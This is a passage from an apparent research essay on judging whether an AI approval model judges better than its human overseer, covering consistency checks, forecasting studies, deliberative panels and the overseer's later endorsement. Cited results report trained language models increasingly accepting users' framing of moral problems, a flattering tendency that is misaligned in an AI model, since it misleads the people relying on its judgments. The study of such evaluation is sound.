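Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students added or multiplied pairs of numbers that appeared for a few seconds, and did every problem twice. The researchers ranked the students by the index and by the average size of their errors, and the two rankings correlated .46. In a second experiment, twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, without using the target's location. The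 golfers' ranking by the index correlated .68 with their ranking by accuracy. With so few golfers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .2 to .9.

They also measured the students' accuracy by correlating their answers with the right ones, which ignores any constant or proportional error. The ranking on that measure correlated .86 with the ranking on the index. A student whose answers are always 20 per cent too high does well on both. So the index seems to have detected random error well but consistent bias hardly at all.

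Agreement with the group predicted accuracy better than the index did in both experiments, with correlations of .70 for arithmetic and .89 for putting. But everyone in those experiments was aiming at the same right answer, which may not be true when people disagree about values.

Results from professional judgments are mixed. *People who judge people* (Weiss, Shanteau and Harries, 2006) found that occupational therapy students scored considerably higher after training in how to prioritise clients, and that their scores before training were related to their course grades. But *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins) found no significant difference between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the danger of flying in various weather conditions. Weiss and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient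 for expertise, and warn that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature will also get one.

### Why a fixed formula looks consistent

A formula can pass consistency checks without making good value judgments. For example, a formula that scores replies by how many letters they contain gives a reply the same score every time, so the denominator of its Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is zero and the index is infinite. Its preferences are also transitive, because if reply A has more letters than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C. Presenting the replies in a different order doesn't change their scores. A formula that rewards short replies or cruelty does equally well on all these checks.

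Any model that always gives a case the same score, including a typical reward model, will make transitive choices. If the score is a weighted sum with positive weights, the model also satisfies dominance for every feature the developer recorded. Such a model is bound to do better than a human overseer on these checks, whatever its values are. If a developer reports that the overseer's choices were intransitive 16 per cent of the time and the model's never were, the difference mostly shows that the model is a formula.

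The 16 per cent could easily come from random error. Suppose the overseer steadily prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but tiredness and mood mean that she picks the reply she prefers only 80 per cent of the time. Her three choices form a cycle if only the choice between A and C goes wrong, or if only that choice goes right. The chance of this is

$$(0.8\times0.8\times0.2)+(0.2\times0.2\times0.8)=0.16$$

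although her steady preferences are perfectly transitive. If she made each choice several times and the developer counted the majority, most of the cycles would disappear.

Some approval models are language models that compare two replies directly, without first scoring each one. Such a model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It may also favour whichever reply comes first, and if it chooses its words partly at random, it can contradict itself when asked the same question again.

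### Checks that a model can fail

Even a program with no randomness can give very different answers to near-identical cases. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent and by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent. In one example, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69 per cent. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

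Some of these failures exposed blunders. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0, because White could now force checkmate. Giving Leela eight times as much search made such inconsistencies only about three to seven times rarer. Yet Leela would beat any amateur, even one whose wrong ratings never changed when the board was rotated. Counting violations helps find mistakes, but it does not show which of two judges is better.

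An obvious way to test value judgments for consistency is to reword a scenario and check whether the model's verdict changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five families of language models on ten moral scenarios, each written in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine scenarios, though with so few scenarios the true rate could be about 20 percentage points lower. The models were less consistent when only people's demographic details changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three of ten scenarios when it answered immediately, and in one of ten when it reasoned first.

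In a larger test, reported in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgments from four models on personal dilemmas, varying how each story was told but not the underlying conflict. For 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous cases, where an overseer would most want help. Some of these flips may be reasonable, because a story's narrator can be a clue to what the story leaves out. A developer who wants to count them as errors has to make sure that both versions contain the same facts.

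One such test presents a quarrel twice, with each of the two people as narrator. A judge who sides with both narrators has contradicted himself. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used this test on a language model trained to argue about moral cases, with the model itself scoring the arguments. The trained model gave stable verdicts when the researchers reordered the material, but it still sided with both narrators about as often as before training (44.0 per cent of the time, against 45.3). It also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5 per cent, against 5.2). A separate model that scored the same answers also found an increase in how often the trained model accepted the user's framing.

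Approval models can also fail because of what they leave out. If two cases differ only in whether the patient agreed to the treatment, a model that works from a summary that omits consent has to give both the same rating. Its ratings will look stable on every rewording check, so the developer will find the failure only by changing something that ought to matter.

Finally, a developer can compare a model with its stated principles. This is easy for a weighted sum. The admissions officer's formula gave the test score six times the weight of the interview, and the officer can say whether he accepts that. With a language model, the developer could ask which considerations should decide a kind of case, and then check whether the model's verdicts follow its answer. If the answer is that consent is decisive, but the model then approves treating a patient who has refused, it fails by its own standard.

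### Making the contest fair

A fair test should not reward a judge for ignoring changes that matter. The developer can prevent this by pairing changes that should not affect the verdict with changes that should reverse it, and by choosing both kinds before anyone sees the ratings. The next table shows invented results for an overseer, her approval model and a formula that approves everything.

| How often the verdict changes when | Overseer | Approval model | Approves everything |
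|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the wording changes | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| The patient's consent changes | 80% | 55% | 0% |

On the rewording check alone, the formula that approves everything scores best and the overseer scores worst. But the overseer changes her verdict on 15 per cent of cases when she sees them again unchanged, so rewording adds only about 3 points to her random error, compared with 10 to the model's. Subtracting the wording row from the consent row gives a simple overall score of 62 points for the overseer, 45 for the model and 0 for the formula that approves everything.

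Running the same checks on a worthless formula, such as one that counts letters, takes little effort and shows which checks are worth keeping. If the letter counter passes a check as easily as the approval model does, the model's success on that check is no evidence about its values. The overseer and the model should also see the same material. If she reads the whole conversation and the model gets a summary, some of their apparent inconsistencies will come from information that only one of them had.

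The developer should also keep some checks out of the model's training, because a model can learn to pass a familiar check without improving on anything else. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that showing a model four chosen examples made it about as stable under reordering as training did, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of posts.

Someone still has to decide which changes to a case should affect the judgment. This is easy for changes in grammar or consent. But people who disagree about whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth may also disagree about whether the patient's age is relevant, so a check that treats age as irrelevant favors one side. The overseer could make these decisions herself. She could still lose, since people do break rules they accept, but the test would cover only the rules she already believes in.

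### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Forecasting can test whether consistency is evidence of accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that most studies have found only weak links between the coherence of people's judgments and their accuracy. Its own study found that unusually accurate forecasters of world events did as well as or better than other people on tests of coherence. In some earlier studies, group forecasts that gave more weight to coherent people were over 30 per cent more accurate than a simple average.

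Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether language models' forecasts obeyed ten rules of probability. They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election offers such a profit. They then compared these violations with the forecasters' Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

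The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question would obey the rule.

| Rule for events A, B and C | Websites | News | Does always saying 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 1 | .60 | −.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of A get the same forecast | .57 | .13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | .51 | .21 | Yes |
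| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | .20 | .02 | Yes |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | .68 | .54 | Yes |
| "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | .14 | −.24 | Yes |
| A is the weighted average of A given B and A given not-B | .20 | −.11 | Yes |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | .20 | .63 | No |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | .92 | .71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | .78 | .75 | No |
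| All ten together | .62 | .49 | |

A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the forecasts differed from what random sampling would produce, gave higher overall correlations of .85 and .66.

A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question breaks three of the rules. Those three have the highest correlations with accuracy for the news questions. Two of them also have the highest for the website questions, but the third correlates only .20. This pattern broadly fits the argument about fixed formulas. A check is better evidence of accuracy if a forecaster with no knowledge cannot pass it. The rewording check, which developers are most likely to use on value judgments, correlated .57 with accuracy in one set of questions and only .13 in the other.

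Paleka and colleagues tested a few forecasters, and they note that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations do not mean that making a given model more consistent will improve its forecasts. They tried this by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts until nobody could profit from the contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

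Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with forecasts from GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They fine-tuned a smaller language model to revise the forecasts for a group of related questions after reading them and the reasoning behind each. This improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and removed between 82 and 90 per cent of the inconsistency, depending on the rule. Two other methods removed all of the inconsistency but did worse on accuracy. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent, and having a language model reconcile them without special training made the score 4.0 per cent worse.

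The fine-tuned model learned from actual outcomes and from penalties for inconsistency and for straying too far from the original forecasts. A developer who tried the same method on an overseer's approvals would have no outcomes, only the two penalties. These would push the ratings towards the nearest consistent set, and in forecasting that step alone produced less than a third of the improvement.

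## Deliberated panels as the standard

Consistency penalties can make an overseer's ratings agree with one another, but they don't show which of two conflicting ratings to keep. To decide, a developer could ask a group of people to study the case more carefully than the overseer had time to. The developer could then use the group's judgment as the reference standard, rather than automatically treating either the overseer or her model as correct.

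### Running a blind panel

Suppose the overseer and her approval model have each approved or rejected 2,000 replies. The developer could compare them in five steps:

1. He picks out the contested cases, where one approved the reply and the other rejected it.
2. He gives these cases to a panel of perhaps five people, with all the material he can find, including anything the overseer or the model did not see. The panel sees both verdicts in random order and in the same format, or sees neither.
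3. Each member writes down a private verdict before anyone speaks.
4. The members look up facts, discuss the case and record a joint verdict with their reasons.
5. The developer counts how often the panel's verdict matches the overseer's and how often it matches the model's.

The panel must not know who or what produced each verdict, since people may trust or distrust a judgment simply because it came from a machine. If the panel also sees reasons, someone should first rewrite them in one style, because a person's reasons and a machine's usually differ in style.

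Suppose the model and the overseer disagree on 200 of the 2,000 replies, and the panel sides with the model on 116 of them and the overseer on 84. They gave the same verdict on the other 1,800, so they score the same there whatever the right answers are. The model's lead is therefore 32 replies in 2,000, or 1.6 percentage points. The panel should still judge a sample of the uncontested cases. It may think both are wrong about some of them, and mixing them in stops members from assuming every case is a close call.

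A case can become contested because the overseer was tired when she judged it, so verdicts from her bad days are overrepresented among the 200 contested cases. That is fair if the developer wants to know whether the model beats her single verdicts. To test whether it beats her steady judgment, she should judge the contested cases again, and the developer should score her second verdicts.

### Why one panel is not enough

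Another panel might have decided some of the 200 cases differently. The developer can find out how many by giving the same cases to a second panel that has had no contact with the first.

Call the verdict that most such panels would give on a case the usual verdict, and let $a$ be the probability that any one panel gives it. Two independent panels agree if both give the usual verdict or neither does, so their rate of agreement $A$ is

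$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\right)$$

If the panels agree on 68 per cent of the contested cases, $a$ is .80. (This treats all the cases as equally hard, which is a simplification.) Let $p$ be the share of contested cases on which the panel backed the model, and $s$ the share on which the usual verdict backs it. A panel backs the model when it gives a usual verdict that favours the model, or departs from one that favours the overseer:

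$$p = a\,s + (1-a)(1-s) \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{p-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

With $p$ at .58 and $a$ at .80, $s$ is about .63. Chance variation between panels makes the contest look closer than it is but doesn't change which side is ahead, provided the panel's errors are equally likely to favour either side. If the panels agree on only half of the contested cases, $a$ is .50 and their verdicts are no better than coin tosses.

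In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely, passing each disputed image round until everyone agreed. The remote panels agreed with the in-person panel at weighted kappas of .92 to .96, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

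These figures are very high, but they cover all the images, including any that every doctor would grade alike. Easy cases inflate agreement between panels just as they inflate retest reliability, so a developer should calculate $A$ from the contested cases alone.

Majority voting alone can also make panels agree more often than individuals do. Suppose that on every contested case 80 per cent of potential panel members lean the same way. Two people chosen at random would agree 68 per cent of the time, while two panels of five that took a majority vote without discussion would agree 89 per cent of the time. The developer can use the private verdicts from step 3 to work out how much the panels' first votes agreed and whether discussion brought them closer. Even perfect agreement would show only that the standard is reliable, since two panels can share a mistake with each other and with the overseer.

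### What extra time adds

One reason to prefer a panel's verdict to the overseer's is that the panel spends longer on the case. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments, made at different speeds by over 800 people, on two tasks with known answers. In one, people compared two quantities without looking anything up, for example judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web.

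Everyone answered with a probability. For the questions about quantities, they had 15 seconds to give a fast answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. For the political statements, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People often started at 50 per cent and grew more confident with time. The slow answers were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had hoped.

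Evans and colleagues attribute much of this to their dataset. Many questions were so easy or so hard that a few more minutes made little difference, and people could stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, which made skill hard to distinguish from luck. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good. They recommend using tasks that need more research, where each bit of extra work improves the answer a little. The small gain is therefore weak evidence against slow judgment in general, and because everyone worked alone, the study did not test the effect of discussion.

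For the political statements, the "known" answer was the verdict of professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact. Evans and colleagues say in a footnote that this ground truth is itself just an especially slow judgment by an expert. The slow answers on that task were therefore moving towards an even slower judgment. A panel can offer only that kind of judgment on a question of values, whereas fact-checkers can often support their verdicts with documents anyone can read.

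The same project shows what can go wrong when judgments are the standard. The researchers scored several algorithms by how well they predicted people's slow answers. One algorithm had every right answer and predicted that everyone would give it with complete confidence. Its average squared error was .216 on the quantities and .242 on the statements, worse than the .138 and .137 of an algorithm that always predicted 50 per cent. The gap is this large because squared error heavily penalizes confident predictions that miss. But any contest scored against people's judgments rewards algorithms for imitating people's doubts and mistakes, so an approval model that was always right would lose points wherever the panel was wrong.

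### What discussion changed for the eye specialists

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared grades reached by discussion with grades reached by vote. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye damage on a five-step scale, from none to the most advanced form. They first graded alone, then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three agreed. The set included 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade fully.

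Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, about 6 per cent, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. Of the 125 images that the panel finally graded as mild disease, the majority had initially graded 58 as no disease. Working alone, the specialists had detected 74 to 82 per cent of the cases that the panel later graded as moderate or worse, and a vote among them would have detected 88 per cent.

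The study had no outside check, such as a more detailed scan, so these figures alone show only that the specialists changed their minds. The reasons for disagreement are better evidence that discussion improved the grades. Three other eye doctors had graded the same images, and their majority grade differed from the panel's on 193. A retina specialist who reviewed these disagreements attributed 69 to tiny bulges in blood vessels that one side had missed and 39 to artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. A doctor who has overlooked a bulge can usually see it once a colleague points to it.

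Some of the discussion was about the official definitions. The specialists found that these left grey areas, such as how to grade an image with numerous haemorrhages, and agreed on sharper boundaries. For swelling near the centre of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits within twice the distance that the protocol for these images specified. The researchers had used the wider distance for another set of images. A different panel could reasonably have set these boundaries differently.

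A panel judging the blunt reply to the grieving man would need to notice that his first message asked for a blunt answer, much as a medical panel notices a missed bulge. It would also need to decide how blunt a reply must be before it counts as cruel, which is like fixing the boundary between two medical grades. The medical case differs because a later scan or the patient's eyesight might show which boundary was more useful.

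Whether the standard came from a vote or a discussion also affected how good the algorithms looked. Krause and colleagues gave their algorithm sharper images and measured how often it ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one. For mild or worse disease, this rate rose from .952 to .984 when the panel's grades were the standard, but by only about .01 when the majority vote was. Anyone relying on the vote might have concluded that sharper images hardly mattered.

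The final algorithm agreed with the panel at a kappa of .84. The three outside doctors scored between .80 and .84. The panel's members scored between .80 and .91 on the grades they gave before the discussion, but they had an advantage because each of them helped set the standard they were scored against. For the same reason, an overseer should not sit on the panel that judges her.

### Groups that guess numbers

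Discussion also improved people's answers in an experiment on general knowledge. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each. The participants then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

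The average of four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 individuals' first answers. Answering a second time doesn't explain this improvement, because it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent on the four questions that nobody had discussed. Later experiments have replicated the main result in other settings.

A single group, however, did no better than the average of five people who had not talked to one another, and two groups did no better than ten such people. The advantage appeared only with three groups or more. Members of a group moved closer together as they talked, while the groups moved further apart, so each group's answer had its own errors, which only averaging over several groups could remove. A developer with 15 people might therefore do better with three panels of five than with one panel of 15. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*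 by Mercier and Claidière describes how small-group discussion makes individual answers more accurate, but discussion also tends to reduce the diversity and independence that make an average accurate.

The groups seem to have done more than average their members' answers. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites an October 2025 preprint in which Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues attribute the accuracy of such groups to their breaking a problem into parts. To estimate the height of a tower,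 for example, one person might guess the number of storeys and another the height of a storey.

If that explanation is right, a group should be better than one person at the factual parts of judging approval, because these have answers. In the case of the blunt reply, one such part is how people in grief usually react to bluntness. The experiments with towers and retinas provide no evidence that a group is also better at weighing hurt against candour.

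### Does reflection improve moral judgment?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral cases influenced their verdicts about as much as it did other people's. Philosophers might resist this effect if they stopped to think, since they seem well placed to benefit from reflection on such cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this possibility with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

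In one scenario, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one. In others, he saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor. Participants rated these acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 among people who read about it first and 4.2 among people who had just read about the push or the drop.

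They also chose between a safe policy and a gamble in a disaster that threatened hundreds of lives. Both options had the same expected number of deaths. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the question described how many people would die, compared with 32 per cent when it described how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first boxcar scenario. The researchers found no sign that the extra reflection reduced the effects of order or wording, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no more resistant to those effects. Reflection did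 lower the share of people who gave both boxcar scenarios the same rating, from 54 to 39 per cent, but this share still depended just as much on which scenario came first.

People's answers to the second disaster shifted towards the answers that others had given to the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this shift to answer the objection that the wording effect is reasonable because "200 people will be saved" may mean that at least 200 will be. If that were the explanation, they argue, people would have responded to the wording in the same way in both disasters. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

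The results make it hard to believe that pausing alone makes an overseer reliable, but they are much weaker evidence against panels. Participants spent a minute and a half alone with an invented case, while a panel might spend an afternoon finding facts with people who disagree. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves suggest that feedback and social support might work where solitary reflection failed. Whether a group resists these effects is still an open question, which a developer should test. If both panels read the cases in the same order and with the same wording, the effects would push both the same way and look like agreement. Giving the second panel a different order and different but equivalent wording would make the effects show up as disagreement between the panels.

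### Agreement and changes of mind

People who disagree about moral questions can often reach a joint verdict. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked live crowds in two countries (3,288 people in one study and 582 in another) to rate how acceptable a controversial action was in each of several scenarios. Groups of three then tried to agree on a rating. A mediation procedure helped groups reach consensus, as did the presence of "confident grays", people who were highly confident in a moderate opinion. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) had pairs of people try to agree face to face on how right or wrong an issue was. The pairs succeeded more often than other people predicted when they imagined such conversations.

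Groups may also converge on practical questions about what to allow. A news report, *Working in groups can help Republicans and Democrats agree*, describes an experiment in which over 600 politically diverse people classified controversial social media posts. Those who worked in groups reached near-perfect agreement on which posts should stay online, compared with 38 per cent agreement among those who worked alone. Of these studies, this one is probably the closest to an overseer's work. It shows that people who interact can settle on a shared way of sorting posts, but not that the way they choose is a good one.

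A joint rating may also be a compromise. If one panel member would rate the blunt reply 2 and another 8, they may settle on 5 because it is halfway, without either having learned anything. This could bias the comparison in the model's favour. A fitted model's ratings usually lie closer to the middle of the scale than the overseer's, because the model leaves out her random error and everything else it could not predict. A panel that compromises will therefore tend to land nearer the model's rating, whatever the quality of the reply. To check for this, the developer can add a dummy model that gives every reply the average rating. If the panel's ratings are closer to the dummy's than to the overseer's on contested cases, the fitted model's closer match to the panel is little evidence that its ratings are better than hers.

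Deliberative polling does not require participants to reach consensus. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then meet to discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts with opposing views. Afterwards, they answer the same questionnaire again confidentially. Their opinions often change, and they usually know more about the issue.

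The knowledge questions have right answers, so they can show that people learned something, but the changes of opinion are harder to interpret. If someone learns that a benefit costs a tenth of what she thought and stops wanting to cut it, the new fact probably explains the change, and most people would call it an improvement. If she changes her mind after another participant tells a moving story, she may have understood something new about the benefit, or the story may only have swayed her. The same doubt applies when a panel's joint verdict differs from its members' first ones. Written reasons can help to settle it, since a developer can check a reason that cites the man's first message, though a reason such as "bluntness is disrespectful" only restates a value that the overseer may not share.

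### Polarised groups and persuasive members

Discussion can push a group towards a more extreme version of what most of its members already thought, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In the general-knowledge experiment, the groups moved further apart, which is a related pattern. But Navajas and colleagues cite studies in which discussion made opinions more moderate.

If the starting majority differs by chance from one panel to the next, polarization pushes their verdicts apart and $A$ falls, so the developer can detect the problem by convening a second panel. If the whole pool of possible members leans the same way, every panel drifts in that direction and $A$ stays high. Comparing each panel's joint verdict with its members' private first verdicts would reveal the drift. The developer then has to judge from the recorded reasons whether the drift is an error or the result of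 good arguments.

A confident speaker can sway a panel in much the same way. In the laboratory version of the general-knowledge experiment, people rated from 0 to 10 how much various influences had contributed to their group's answers. Across the four questions, they rated following whoever sounded most confident between 6.0 and 6.9, not far below sharing arguments, at about 7.7. They rated following the people least willing to change their minds between 2.1 and 3.3. These ratings are self-reports, and someone who gave in to a forceful colleague may sincerely remember being convinced.

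Simple rules reduce the danger. Having members give their first verdicts privately prevents the first speaker from setting everyone's starting point, and a chair can ask the quietest members to speak first. The panel could also finish with a secret ballot, as in a deliberative poll. If the joint verdict was unanimous but the ballot was three to two, the developer should treat the case as undecided.

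### Whose values the panel applies

A panel of bereavement counsellors might reject the blunt reply while a panel of newspaper editors approved it, even if both knew every relevant fact and argued in good faith. The developer who picks the members may therefore be deciding the result, even if he never sees the cases.

The developer can measure how much the choice of group matters by drawing two panels from each. Suppose two panels from the same profession, whether counsellors or editors, agree on 85 per cent of the contested cases, but a panel of counsellors and a panel of editors agree on only 60 per cent. The 15 per cent disagreement within each profession reflects chance and the particular members. The additional 25 percentage points of disagreement between the professions come mostly from whatever differs between them. If the model does better than the overseer when judged against one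 profession's panels but worse when judged against the other's, the developer can't claim that the model judges better without also claiming that the first profession has the better values.

Choosing panel members at random from the public makes the choice less arbitrary and suits a system that serves the public. But random selection doesn't give the public's values authority over the overseer's. If the overseer runs a hospice and has decided that its assistant should never be blunt, a panel's preference for candour doesn't show that she made a mistake.

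The developer could instead give the panel the overseer's written principles and some of her past verdicts with reasons, and ask it to predict what she would approve if she had studied the case as they have. The panel's verdict is then an estimate of her informed or reflective judgment. Members who disagree with her can still make this prediction, much as a judge can apply a law he would have voted against. But people tend to assume that others would come to share their view on reflection, so the members' own values would probably influence their predictions. The developer could record what each member personally prefers to see how closely the predictions follow it. Alternatively, the panel could report only the facts and send the case back to the overseer, whose later verdict would then be the standard.

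A panel has the strongest case against the overseer's judgment when her error is factual. If the panel's reasons show that she missed the man's first message, its verdict counts against hers whatever its members think about candour. The developer could report the panel's score separately for cases decided on a fact the overseer lacked and cases decided on a difference of values. A model that does better than the overseer only in the second kind of case agrees with the panel's values more than she does, which the developer may not want.

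### What a verdict costs

Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans and colleagues, estimates on its *Predicting Slow Judgments* page that one slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a panel of five would need 5,000 hours for the 200 contested cases. Even at one hour per judgment, the panel would need 1,000 hours, and a second panel repeating a quarter of the cases would add 250.

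A developer can more easily use panel deliberation for a test than for training. Krause and colleagues had specialists discuss the images used to test their algorithm and another 3,737, about 0.22 per cent of the development images, which guided choices such as the design of the network. They did not do this for the 1.6 million images used to train the algorithm. A developer could similarly train an approval model on quick ratings and use panel verdicts to choose between versions, as long as the final test uses separate panel verdicts.

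Evans and colleagues also explored predicting slow judgments from fast ones, so that fewer slow judgments would be needed. The predictions could also serve as an approval model. *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes an agent that takes whichever action would get the highest approval after slow judgment, which is close to Christiano's Arthur. In tests, the researchers hid the slow answers for about 97 per cent of the training examples. For questions about quantities, a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question still predicted slow answers with an average squared error of .114, compared with .098 when all the slow answers were available and .138 for always predicting 50 per cent. The regression therefore kept about 60 per cent of its advantage over always predicting 50 per cent.

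That result probably overstates how well the method works, because the fast and slow answers in this dataset were so alike. A panel is most useful on contested cases, where a quick judgment and a careful one are likely to differ. The regression also needs some people's answers to the very question it is predicting, so it could not score a reply that nobody had rated, and most of the replies an approval model has to score are unrated.

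## Later endorsement as the standard

A developer who doesn't want to bring in anyone else's values can go back to the overseer. Suppose she judged the blunt reply quickly in January. In June, after she has had time to think, learned more about the case or seen how the man reacted, the developer asks her which verdict she now accepts. He can use her later endorsement as the reference standard for both her January rating and the model's. This costs far less than a panel, and she has as much right to decide in June as in January. However, the way he asks the question affects what her answer measures.

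### Three ways to ask

In January the overseer gave the reply 3 out of 10 and the model gave it 6. The developer could return to the case in any of these ways:

- Judging afresh. She reads the conversation again without seeing either rating, and gives it a new one.
- Choosing between unlabelled ratings. She sees the 3 and the 6 in random order, without being told whose they are, and picks the one she finds more acceptable.
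- Hearing the model's case. She learns that the model gave the reply 6, reads its reasons and says whether she now agrees.

A fresh rating measures her steady judgment if only the date has changed. If she has learned new facts, the rating comes closer to her informed judgment, and if she has thought about the case at length, it comes closer to her reflective judgment. She might also rate the reply 9, which would suggest that both January ratings were too low.

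The unlabelled choice measures only which of the two judgments she prefers. It is most useful for complicated judgments, such as two edited versions of a reply, because it can be hard to tell which one a fresh judgment is closer to. It adds almost nothing for plain verdicts, since she would have chosen between "approve" and "reject" anyway. She may also recognise her own rating and defend it, so the developer should leave a long gap between the rating and the choice.

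The third design measures whether the model's case convinces her. She may learn from that case that the man asked for a blunt answer, but she could also agree because of clever phrasing or a habit of deferring to machines. The first two designs limit persuasion because she never reads the model's arguments. Whoever selects the new facts can still steer her, so that person should have seen neither verdict.

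She would change her mind on some contested cases without any new facts, because they include many that she judged on a bad day. Suppose the developer sends back 200 contested cases, adding new facts to a random half of them. She switches to the model's verdict on 32 of the 100 cases without new facts and 47 of the 100 with them. The facts account for about 15 of the 47 switches, a difference of slightly more than two standard errors. Even with the facts, she keeps her first verdict in most cases, so the model has not beaten her by this standard.

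If the system acts on her verdicts, then even after living with the results she has seen only what followed from the replies she approved, not what would have followed from those she blocked. In contested, low-stakes cases, the developer could choose at random whether to carry out her verdict or the model's, then ask her months later which decisions she would reverse. If she tends to defend whatever happened, that tendency should affect both groups of cases.

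### The jobs people took

A 1971 study by George Huber and colleagues of job seekers' eventual choices was an early behavioural version of this test. John and Edwards give separate results for people with and without job experience. The table shows how well each type of model reproduced people's ratings of jobs, and how often its top-ranked job was the one they took.

| | Regression on their ratings | Weights they stated |
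|---|---|---|
| Experienced: correlation with their ratings | .80 | .62 |
| Experienced: ranked the job taken first | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Inexperienced: correlation with their ratings | .41 | .67 |
| Inexperienced: ranked the job taken first | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The regression matched the experienced people's ratings better, but it less often picked the job they took. A developer who chose between two approval models by how well they fitted the overseer's ratings could therefore choose the one the overseer would later endorse less often. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference comes from three people out of 15 and could easily be due to chance.

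The study had several weaknesses. Some people could not get the job they wanted, and others probably chose for reasons outside the five features in the models. Huber and colleagues included only jobs that the applicant considered acceptable, and they had to estimate most salaries. Job interviews may also have changed what people wanted after the researchers had fitted the models. John and Edwards were surprised that the models did as well as they did, and suggested that the stated weights may have done best partly because these problems affected them less.

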